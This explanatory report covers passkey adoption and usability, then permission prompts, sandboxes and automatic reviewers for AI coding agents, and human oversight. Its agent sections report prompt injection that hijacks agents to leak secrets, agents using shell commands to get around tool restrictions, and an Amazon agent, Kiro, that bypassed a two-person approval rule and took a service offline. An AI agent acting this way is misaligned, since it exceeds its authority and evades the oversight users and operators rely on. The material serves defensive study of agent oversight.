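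Success meant finishing in time without a mistake serious enough to let an attacker in. Of the 20 students with passkeys, 18 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 20 who managed their own keys. Every student could explain that a private key should not be shared, yet a fifth of those who managed their own keys exposed their private key, including one who uploaded it to an online document service. In the same group, 70% wrongly thought they had succeeded.

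The researchers were testing their own invention, though they did not tell the students which method was theirs. They report that setup took an average of 5.5 minutes with passkeys and nearly 22 minutes without, but these averages leave out people who failed, so the 22-minute figure seems to rest on two students. The gap in success is much too large to be due to chance. The result also suggests that better teaching would not have made PGP usable, because these students understood what the keys were for and still mishandled them.

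### From security keys to synced passkeys

In a 2012 paper, Joseph Bonneau, Cormac Herley and two colleagues compared 35 ways to log in. They judged each by 25 criteria covering usability (such as having nothing to memorise), ease of deployment (such as a low cost per user) and security (such as resistance to phishing). No replacement kept all the advantages of passwords, which are free, work on any computer and are easy to reset. Many were more secure, but better security had never been enough to displace passwords.

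The framework still helps identify what passkeys leave unsolved. Kayali and colleagues scored their own system at 22.5 out of 25. They gave it no credit for recovery, because someone whose laptop is stolen could lose access to every server at once.

Hardware security keys came before passkeys. They are small devices that plug into a computer or connect wirelessly and sign a challenge when the owner touches them. At first, people mostly used them as a second step after a password. Google required its staff to use them, and said in 2018 that it had had no reported or confirmed takeovers of staff work accounts since. This result is self-reported and has no comparison group, but Google's staff must have been attractive targets.

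Ordinary users had less reason to buy a separate device, carry it and keep a spare. In 2019 the World Wide Web Consortium adopted Web Authentication (WebAuthn) as a technical standard. It gave every website the same way to ask a browser for a key pair, and the authenticator could be a phone or laptop that people already owned. But each credential stayed on one device, so someone with a phone, a tablet and a laptop had to enrol all three at every website. Anyone who lost their only enrolled device needed another way to sign in.

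Synced passkeys removed most of that work. In 2022 Apple and Google announced that their password managers would copy encrypted passkeys to all of a user's devices, and Microsoft followed. A person can now enrol once, buy a new phone and find every passkey already there.

The drawback of syncing passkeys is that the private key no longer exists in only one piece of hardware. *Moving Beyond Passwords* (Reittinger, Glas and Pernul, 2026) points out that the syncing service and all the user's devices now need protection too. An attacker who gets into someone's Apple or Google account, and past any further checks on a new device, may obtain all the passkeys synced through that account.

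For most people this is a good trade, since the alternative is usually a reused password. An administrator who can open everyone's files has more reason to use a key that cannot leave its hardware. In a survey by the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that develops these login standards, half of the organisations that had begun using passkeys used both kinds (FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026)).

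### What users make of passkeys

In 2020, before synced passkeys existed, Sanam Ghorbani Lyastani and colleagues compared security keys with passwords in a laboratory. Reittinger and colleagues, who review this and later studies, report that people generally find such logins more usable and acceptable than passwords. The advantage is largest on phones, and when people use a device they already own instead of a separate security key. But people worry about recovering their accounts, and a field study by two of the same researchers found that longer use exposed problems with syncing between different companies' products.

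Many people also misunderstand what happens to their fingerprint when they use a passkey. Someone who wrongly thinks that the website receives a copy has a sensible reason to refuse a passkey. Leona Lassak and colleagues studied these misconceptions in 2021 and found that well-chosen prompts could reduce them.

A blog post, *Yep, Passkeys Still Have Problems* (2025), argues that it is hard to picture what a passkey is. Some users may think their passkeys are stored only on their phone because they created the first one there. Passwords are at least familiar, and people can write them down and look at them. Passkeys therefore do well on one half of the 1975 principle, because people can use them correctly out of habit, but poorly on the other, because people may have little idea of what they have.

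People may not need to understand how passkeys work for everyday use, but that understanding matters when they must decide whether to create one, and even more when something goes wrong.

### Prompts to enrol

Most people encounter passkeys in a prompt that appears while they are doing something else, and these prompts are inconsistent. Ramat, Kartchner and Seamons examined 111 websites in the first five months of 2025 to see how people find, set up, use and remove passkeys. The experience varied widely from site to site, and several sites shared the same design problems.

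Reittinger and colleagues tested prompts on 3,680 users of a European service for booking medical appointments, between February and July 2025. They assigned people at random to different versions, with 184 in each group. The table gives the share who created a passkey at two of the five moments they studied:

| Version of the prompt | New users registering | Existing users logging in |
|---|---|---|
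| Passkey and password buttons side by side | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| The same, with an explanation of passkeys | 33.2% | 27.7% |
| Large coloured passkey button, plain password button | 46.2% | 39.1% |
| Passkey setup starts by default, password offered if the user cancels | 55.4% | 52.2% |

The explanation seems to have helped, though its effect fell just short of the researchers' strict threshold for significance. A bigger button helped more, much as design had mattered more than wording in Chrome's certificate warning.

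A choice that depends so heavily on a page's layout is hardly an informed one, and in that respect the passkey prompts resemble cookie banners. But with passkeys, the website's operator and the user mostly want the same thing. Users usually end up safer if they accept the passkey default without thinking, while they get little from accepting tracking cookies.

Between 40% and 56% of the people in the table who started to create a passkey finished, depending on the version. The prompts could get people to begin, but something later in the process still put many of them off. The lead researcher owns the booking service, and the results include only people who agreed to take part and filled in a short survey, who may be more patient than most. The trial also did not measure whether people used their passkeys the following month.

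### Login success and speed

The best-known figures on how well passkeys work come from the FIDO Alliance, which pooled data from companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft in October 2025. It reported that 93% of passkey sign-ins succeeded, compared with 63% for other methods. Sign-ins took 8.5 seconds on average with a passkey and 31.2 seconds without one. Companies also had 81% fewer helpdesk incidents about logging in.

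Passkey logins succeeded about one and a half times as often, since the "30% higher" success rate the alliance reports is a difference of 30 percentage points. Only 7 in 100 attempts failed with passkeys, compared with 37 in 100 without them.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward passkeys. The slower methods included emailed links or codes, text messages and signing in through another company's account. A password manager that fills in the password would presumably be much faster. People who have enrolled a passkey were not randomly assigned to do so, and they may have newer phones and more confidence than those who haven't. The companies that supplied the data had also already chosen to promote passkeys. Touching a sensor plausibly takes less time than waiting for a text message, but the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

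### Adoption in late 2026

The number of passkeys has grown quickly. The FIDO Alliance counted more than 3 billion in October 2025, according to Mobile ID World's *FIDO Alliance Reports 3 Billion Passkeys in Use*. By May 2026 it estimated 5 billion, according to Shamas (2026), the alliance's marketing chief. One person can hold dozens of passkeys, so these totals don't show how many people use them or how often.

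Other figures address that question more directly. Dashlane, which sells a password manager, analysed millions of its users' logins between July 2025 and June 2026. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that passkey logins nearly doubled in a year, to 2.5 million a month. *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (FIDO Alliance, 2025) gives shares for the large companies that pooled their data. The alliance's 2026 report covers 11,000 consumers and 1,400 workplace decision-makers in ten countries.

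| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers who say they have enabled a passkey | 75% | FIDO Alliance, April 2026 survey |
| Dashlane users who store at least one passkey | 57% | Muncaster |
| Accounts with a passkey at participating companies | 36% | FIDO Alliance, 2025 index |
| Organisations where staff mainly log in with passkeys | 30% | FIDO Alliance, April 2026 survey |
| Dashlane users' logins to Google | 28% | Muncaster |
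| All sign-ins at participating companies | 26% | FIDO Alliance, 2025 index |
| Dashlane users' logins to Amazon | 17% | Muncaster |
| Dashlane users' logins to eBay | 8% | Muncaster |

The shares mostly fall as the measure moves from what people report, to what they have set up, to how they log in. The 75% is probably too high, because the survey was online and covered people who regularly log in to things, and some of them may have counted unlocking a phone with a fingerprint as using a passkey. Having a passkey is now common, but most logins still don't use one, even at companies that have promoted passkeys for years.

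At those companies, 93% of accounts could have had a passkey, so lack of technical support is not the main obstacle there. Support is less common on the rest of the web. Bhardwaj and Sastry scanned the 100,000 most popular websites and detected passkey support on 9,397 of the roughly 78,000 they could examine. Support ranged from 20% of the top 100 sites to 6.9% of those in the bottom half of the list. Most of this support was indirect, since three-quarters of the supporting sites had a "Sign in with Google" button, which lets people use a passkey for their Google account even if the site has none of its own.

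Security specialists are not much further ahead. Yubico, which makes security keys, and Okta, which sells login services, surveyed 1,890 technology and security professionals in nine countries. Although 87% said they were familiar with passkeys, the most common way of logging in at work was still a username and password, at 43% (Pogorelec (2026), in *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*). Half had received a username and password when they started their job. Lack of knowledge can't explain these results, and few employees can change how they log in at work.

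In the FIDO Alliance's workplace survey, by contrast, only 11% of organisations rely mainly on a password alone. Another 46% add a code or an app approval to the password, so an attacker could still phish the main login at 57% of organisations. The alliance describes the 57% in one place as a share of organisations that have deployed passkeys, and elsewhere as a share of organisations in general. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, and all three organisations want to see more passkeys or security keys in use. The surveys' only common finding is that passwords still dominate at work.

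Lassak and colleagues returned to the subject in 2024 to study why companies were not deploying passkeys. In the alliance's 2026 survey, organisations cited obstacles such as old internal systems (38%), budgets (35%) and concerns about restoring access to accounts (33%). Official bodies, like the industry, have begun to promote passkeys. Muncaster notes that Report Fraud, Britain's national fraud reporting service, recommends them as one of the best defences against account takeover.

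### Lost phones and dependence on one provider

The worry about recovery that users expressed in 2020 has lessened but not gone away. Someone who loses a phone can now restore their passkeys by signing in to the same Apple or Google account on a new one. But if they also lose access to that account, they may lose all their passkeys. The usual advice is to keep a second passkey somewhere else, such as on a security key. This works well, but people tend to put it off.

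Employers can restore access more easily because somebody can check who is asking. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, 89% of organisations were confident they could restore an employee's access. Their methods included a secure administrator-run process (51% of the confident ones), more than one credential or device per employee (41%), and having a manager or colleague vouch for the person (40%). However, these organisations may not have tested their procedures, and an impostor could persuade a helpdesk to restore access to an employee's account.

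A company that holds all of a person's passkeys has some power over that person. *Yep, Passkeys Still Have Problems* says that passkeys on Apple devices do not sync to other companies' devices, so Apple's customers may feel more "trapped" than most. Two solutions are to keep passkeys in an independent password manager that runs on every kind of device and to let people move their passkeys. AllMind AI's *Apple @ Work* reports that Apple's version 26 operating systems can transfer passkeys between Apple's password manager and others. A transfer helps someone who is leaving Apple more than someone who uses an iPhone and a Windows computer every day.

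Employers tend to have the opposite concern. Of the organisations that reported technical or recovery obstacles, 39% were worried that people could export synced passkeys. If employees can move a passkey to a new password manager, they can also move it somewhere their employer does not control. No single design can fully satisfy both groups, which is a good reason to keep offering hardware keys for work.

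### Shared devices and intruders' passkeys

Passwords are easy to use on a borrowed computer. With a passkey, the user can scan a QR code on the login page with their own phone. The phone connects to the computer by Bluetooth, so it has to be nearby, and then signs the login challenge without the passkey ever reaching the borrowed machine. This is safer than typing a password into a library computer, but it doesn't work if the user's phone is at home or out of battery. Shared workplace machines, such as a terminal on a shop floor, were another obstacle for 39% of the organisations with technical concerns.

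Sharing a home with an attacker is more dangerous. In *Maybe there's only one passkey?*, Daffalla, Myers and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone with brief access to an account, such as an abusive partner, adds their own passkey. They set up test accounts with Google, PayPal and LinkedIn. Posing as the intruder, they logged in once with the victim's password, created a passkey on a separate iPhone, and used it to log in again.

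They then asked 31 people to investigate and secure the accounts on behalf of a friend or client. This required removing the intruder's passkey, changing the password and ending the intruder's open session. Nobody managed all three without help. All the participants had degrees, 14 of them in technical subjects, and seven worked at a clinic that helps victims of this kind of abuse. The participants had also practised creating a passkey beforehand.

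Some users assumed that changing the password would be enough to keep an intruder out, as it more or less used to be. Others trusted Google's Security Checkup and stopped after completing it, but this guided review of account settings did not mention passkeys. Google gave different passkeys from the same provider almost identical labels. LinkedIn did not email users when someone added a passkey to their account. PayPal and LinkedIn told users who removed a passkey to also delete it from the device that held it, but the intruder had that device.

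People might try harder, or know more, when the account is their own. Even so, with no successes among 31 people, the true success rate for a similar group is unlikely to be much above 10%. The participants had trouble because they didn't clearly understand what passkeys are, and someone who thinks a passkey is their own fingerprint won't look for a passkey that belongs to a stranger.

Websites could fix much of this by sending an alert about every new passkey, labelling each one with its device and date, and including passkeys in their security reviews. Some also need to give victims a way to shut an intruder out, which *A Framework for Abusability Analysis* found missing in the worst cases among the 19 services it examined.

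### The password left in place

Bhardwaj and Sastry found that large services mostly offer passkeys in addition to passwords. This makes the change easier for users, but their passwords can still be phished. A fake site can't use Ben's passkey, but it can display a message that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for his password instead. He might be suspicious if he hasn't typed it for a year, but nearly everyone in the bank login study accepted a similar notice about maintenance.

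Passkeys still bring some benefit to an account that keeps its password. Logging in is quicker, and a person who usually logs in with a passkey exposes the password less often. A password kept only as a backup can also be a random one from a password manager. But against a determined phisher, the account is about as safe as its weakest login method.

Removing the password moves the problem to account recovery. If a website lets anyone who has lost their passkey back in through an emailed link, the account is only as secure as the email account. If it offers no such route, some honest customers will lose their accounts for good. Among organisations that still used passwords in the FIDO Alliance's survey, 16% said they did so because their present mix of passwords and second steps was good enough, 16% blamed old systems, and 16% cited concerns about recovery.

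A website could first remove passwords for users who have passkeys on two separate devices or with two providers, since they are the least likely to need a password again. It could also treat a password login as suspicious if the account normally uses a passkey, and ask for further proof of identity. Few companies have made passkeys compulsory. LY Corporation, which runs Yahoo Japan, has given its users until spring 2027 to switch, and many of them will be without a password for the first time.

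## Permission prompts for AI agents

A browser can tell whether a passkey belongs to the site on the screen by comparing two addresses. But nothing stored on a computer shows whether the user wants an AI agent to delete a particular folder or add insurance to a plane ticket, so many agents ask first. A phone app may need to ask for camera access only once, while an agent fixing a program can ask many times because it may run hundreds of commands in one session.

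### From the model to the prompt

An agent consists of a language model and a program called a harness, which carries out the model's requests. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe how a request reaches the user of a coding agent, the kind that writes and runs software:

1. The user gives the agent a task in ordinary words.
2. The model produces a tool call, a structured request to do something such as edit a file or run a command.
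3. The harness compares the call with its rules, which tell it to go ahead, refuse or ask the user.
4. If it has to ask, the harness pauses the agent and displays a permission prompt.
5. The harness returns the result to the model, which chooses the next call.

The rules differ between products, so a request that causes a prompt in one may cause none in another. Zhong and colleagues recorded these defaults for the agents' built-in file tools:

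| Agent | Changing a file in the project | Reaching a file elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | Ask |
| Codex | Allow | Ask to read, refuse to write |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask |
| Gemini CLI | Ask | Refuse |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask | Refuse |

Agents also run shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything the user could do. The file rules don't apply to these commands, so most harnesses compare their text with a list of patterns. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, at first asked for permission for every shell command and file change by default, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) mentions a few exceptions for safe commands, such as one that displays a file.

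A prompt about a shell command usually shows the command itself. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed a line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the new word. One option approved the command and turned off future prompts for "sed -i", which edits files in place. A user who chose it would also have approved later edits to other files.

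Shorter commands can reveal even less. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever instructions the file contains, and the prompt doesn't show them.

Prompts about money can be much clearer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people saw plain-language requests, such as one to buy a $25 airport lounge pass. Every prompt named the amount, the recipient or the data involved, and kept technical names behind a "more info" icon. Yan wrote these descriptions for a simulation. When a real agent connects to an outside service, the service's developer usually supplies the tool's description, and no central authority checks that it covers everything the tool does.

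### Signs of strain

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, such as a wiped drive, and the rest demonstrated an attack or pointed out a weakness. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting often called "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"). In 31, the permission prompt lacked the information the user needed to make an informed decision.

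The 80 reports don't show how dangerous it is to turn prompts off, because nobody knows how many people did so without incident. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The 80 reports are about 28% of the 290, which is close to the share one would expect if turning off prompts made no difference. The comparison is very rough, since the figures cover different products and periods, but it does not suggest that the prompts helped.

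Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

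The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so their actual habits are probably worse. However, more than three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra powers more closely. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other permissions. That is sensible for most files but not for passwords or keys, because an agent that has read a secret can leak it. Leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified.

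Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company's figure was 97%. As with User Account Control in Windows, most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. People may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous, so the two rates measure different things. Still, they suggest that users will say no when asked about the work they requested.

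Many users had also found ways to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 62% had used the bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Others had written rules that let any Python program run, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

Anthropic then tested whether people would notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The reviewer caught 800 commands that the testers missed, and the testers caught only 6 that the reviewer missed.

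The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people, and Anthropic does not explain how it decided when to show the command.

The company was arguing for its own product, and the testers had none of their own files at risk. People in a test often feel safe and want to finish the task, as the browser warning studies found. Developers at work may well do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do about six times better to match the automatic reviewer, and the 97% approval rate gives little reason to expect that.

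Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Blockchain News reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5% to 9% of turns. Experienced users thus seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. This keeps their attention on the task, but an interruption comes too late if the action takes a second and can't be undone.

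Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that people who deploy agents must often choose between letting them run and approving every step. An obvious compromise is to let users write rules in advance, so they decide once for each kind of action.

### Yan's experiment

Yan tested this on 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day, which included sorting email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up in the evening. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

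The participants used one of three designs:

- Approving every action: the participant allowed or refused all 18.
- Automatic review: a language model had judged each action beforehand. It allowed eight and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- Rules in advance: before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fitted no category and ran automatically.

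| | Approving every action | Automatic review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Setting rules in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action, after adjustment for the particular actions and their order (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between advance rules and automatic review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead under every design. People felt equally in control under all three, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how well they were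 protected.

The rules had so little effect because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people in this group faced a total of 245 cases of overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

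It is harder to explain why these participants approved so much more than people who saw every action. Part of the reason may be that anyone who chose "never" saw no prompts in that category, which left more permissive people to answer them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the overall blocking rate includes those who chose "never" and was still the lowest. Writing rules may also have made people feel that they had already been careful, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

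Yan first assigned people to designs at random, then recruited extra participants only for the rules group, which raises another doubt about the result. But among the 94 people from the original random assignment, rules in advance still did 25 points worse than approving every action.

"Overreach" here means going beyond the assigned task, which is not always unwelcome. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and at least 84% of people approved it under every design. Many of them may have been glad of the help. They are less likely to have all welcomed the agent reading their private messages, yet participants with "ask" rules approved that 74% of the time, compared with 35% for people who were asked to approve every action.

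Participants' earlier answers support the same conclusion. Before the simulated day, they had said what they wanted in a few sample cases. When an action they had answered "never" to later appeared in a prompt, they approved it 24 times out of 56.

In automatic review, the model sent every case of overreach to the user, and users approved 46% of them. If the software had blocked those ten actions instead of asking, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven actions the user needed. Whether blocking would be better depends on how easily the assistant could find another way to do the work.

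A day of 18 prompts with nothing at stake tests patience only mildly, and it can't show how people would respond in the third week, after "ask" rules have produced hundreds of prompts. Yan's categories were also broad. Someone who wants the airport taxi but not the lounge pass can't express that with a single rule about spending, so "ask" is a reasonable choice. But this doesn't explain the rules for private information. Every action in that category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without blocking anything legitimate, yet 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". They didn't know in advance what would come up, and "ask" let them decide later.

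### Turan's model of a tired reviewer

If each prompt uses up some attention, asking about everything could be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out with a simple model. A reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of checks, called the capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further check, until it reaches a floor of 20%. For check number *n* and capacity *C*:

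reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*), for *n* above *C*, and never less than 0.2.

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is perfectly reliable for the first 25 checks. Reliability then falls to 50% at the 50th check (1 − 0.02 × 25) and to 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, and judged 83 of them risky enough to need a person's approval or an outright block. Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. Software then let the low-scoring actions run and passed the rest to the reviewer. A risky action can get through if the software lets it run or the tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold for review reduces the software's mistakes but increases the reviewer's.

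| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to pass on | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 checks | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 checks | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 checks | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes 16 of 80 checks at the lowest reliability when the software passes on 64% of the actions, compared with 61 of 125 when it passes on all of them. Some risky actions get through among the 45 lowest-scoring ones that the software doesn't pass on, but the reviewer catches enough of the other risky actions to make up for it.

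Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. The result depends on that assumption, because if reliability fell slowly enough, the reviewer would do best to see everything. The model also doesn't account for reviewers recovering during breaks. The risk labels are one person's judgments of a small set of deliberately difficult cases.

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew, as Turan supposed, but their catch rate fell from about 17% to 5%, not from 100% to 20%. If developers at work perform similarly, showing them fewer prompts will help only a little, because they miss most dangerous commands even when fresh. Prompts would then also need to be easier to judge.

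### Ways to ask less often

Every proposal for reducing prompts moves trust from the person's answer to something else.

| Remedy | What a person still decides | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Where the boundary lies, and exceptions to it | The operating system, and the agent's conduct inside the boundary |
| Automatic review | The task, and what to do after repeated blocks | A model's reading of what the user meant |
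| Information-flow rules | Actions that software can't show to be within the rules | The labels on the data, the rules and the tools |
| Approval of a plan | Whether the approach is right | That the plan is complete and the agent keeps to it |
| Reversible actions | Whether to keep the result | That the changes can really be undone |

A sandbox is a boundary the operating system enforces around a program. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can change files only in the current folder and can contact only approved internet addresses. These limits also cover any program a command starts, and the user gets a prompt only when something tries to cross them. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic presented sandboxing as an answer to approval fatigue. In the company's internal tests, sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84%.

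The sandbox must restrict both file and network access. A web page may contain hidden instructions that hijack the agent, an attack called prompt injection. If the sandbox restricted only files, the hijacked agent could still send the attacker any secret it could read. If it restricted only the network, the agent could alter system files and escape the sandbox.

Inside the sandbox, the agent can still delete the whole project. The sandbox may also be too restrictive for ordinary work. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports involving sandboxes that fitted the work badly, including some that blocked a project's own tests. Harnesses often then offer to run the failed command outside the sandbox, which brings the prompts back and tempts people to turn the sandbox off. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort into this kind of containment, and says that many of its most surprising security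 failures happened there.

In automatic review, a model checks the agent's actions instead of the user. For *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 deployed agent systems in April 2026. They found that 15 used approval prompts, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 followed written policies. They found none that used a model to check actions against the user's intent, and took this as evidence that people can't be removed from the decision. That evidence was soon outdated, because Anthropic had released a preview of such a reviewer in March, and in August it became the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans.

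The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. For other actions, the reviewer runs a fast check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

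In Anthropic's early tests, the full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to overwrite the project's history. The user could immediately say whether they meant that, but only if they were still reading the prompts.

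False alarms matter less when they block an agent's action than when they show a person a browser warning. If one in 250 actions were wrongly blocked, a person would soon learn to click through the warnings, but an agent tries something else.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with testers because users had chosen their own settings and another model graded the harm. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

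Wang, Li and Tian object that an attacker who can fool the agent's model may be able to fool the reviewer's too. Fixed information-flow rules avoid this because ordinary software applies them. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) label all the data an agent handles with whether it comes from a trusted source and who may read it. New data inherits the strictest labels of whatever went into it, so a summary of two documents can go only to people who may read both. An action with consequences can run automatically only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it. If the software can't show that an action complies, it asks a person.

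They also reduced the number of questions by changing what the agent asks. Suppose an email from an untrusted source lists ten jobs. The agent could request approval for each job, or ask once whether the user trusts the email. In simulated banking, travel and office tasks, their design cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. But one careless answer about a malicious email would then approve all ten jobs. The rules also guard only against hostile data, so an agent that misunderstands a trusted instruction can do damage without breaking them.

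Approving a plan takes one decision, made while the user is still thinking about the task. The 39% rejection rate suggests people take this decision seriously. But a plan lists the steps the agent expects to take, and some of the worst surprises come from steps the agent adds later when something fails. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 people preferred to confirm some intermediate steps instead of only the end result, since one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

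When an agent's actions are reversible, users can wait to see the effects before deciding whether to accept them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what the command did and undo it. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions.

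Nobody can take back a leaked password or a sent email, so YoloFS still asks before an agent reads sensitive files. It also relies on the user to check the final list of changes carefully, and reviewing finished work has its own difficulties. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should at least show whether an action can be undone, so that people know which prompts to spend time on.

### Checking every access without asking about it

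Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, but it does not require a person to do the checking. On Multics the computer did it, and Saltzer and Schroeder used a separate word, "prescript", for rules that brought in human judgment. Complete mediation therefore does not require an AI agent to prompt the user before each action, and such prompts do not prove that the principle conflicts with psychological acceptability.

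Prompts about commands don't achieve complete mediation. A user who approves a command to build a program also approves whatever its build script does, which might include reading the user's secret keys. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents could use shell commands to get around the rules on built-in tools, for example by printing a file that the built-in tool wasn't allowed to read. Users were answering many prompts while important accesses went unchecked. YoloFS checks every file access but asks the user about only a few.

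The computer has no record of what the user wanted. An agent normally runs with all of its user's permissions. If it tries to delete the user's photographs, the operating system checks whether the user may delete them and correctly allows it. But the agent has far more authority than its task requires, which is a failure of least privilege.

Excessive access can also let an agent bypass human approval. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe an Amazon agent, Kiro, that was supposed to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve such changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety research, lists least privilege and human oversight as separate principles for managing the risks of agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), and the Kiro incident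 is a good reason to apply both.

Users might use their attention better by granting authority for a whole task, for instance by setting a folder to work in, a spending limit and a list of people the agent may write to. Software could then check every action against those limits. Yan's participants were reluctant to commit to broad rules in advance, but people may find narrower ones easier to accept. Yan suggests that an agent could propose them from experience, so that someone who keeps approving messages to one colleague could agree to stop being asked about that colleague.

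Salerno and colleagues advise caution in inferring preferences from repeated approvals, which may instead reflect fatigue or a deadline. An agent that learned from the testers in Anthropic's experiment would have concluded that they were happy to run dangerous commands. If software proposes a rule, it should therefore ask the user to confirm it separately, when no work is waiting for the answer.

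## Human review of AI work and the legal duty to oversee

A person can oversee an AI agent without approving each step, either by checking its finished work, such as a program or a shortlist of job applicants, or by watching a system run and stepping in when something goes wrong. These methods cause fewer interruptions, but the overseer has to find errors in work that is mostly sound, and the law increasingly relies on people to do so.

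### What automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty of overseeing automated systems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over if it fails. Taking over requires skill and an up-to-date picture of what the machine is doing, but operators get little practice while it runs well. They also tend to take over when something unusual has happened, which is when the job is hardest.

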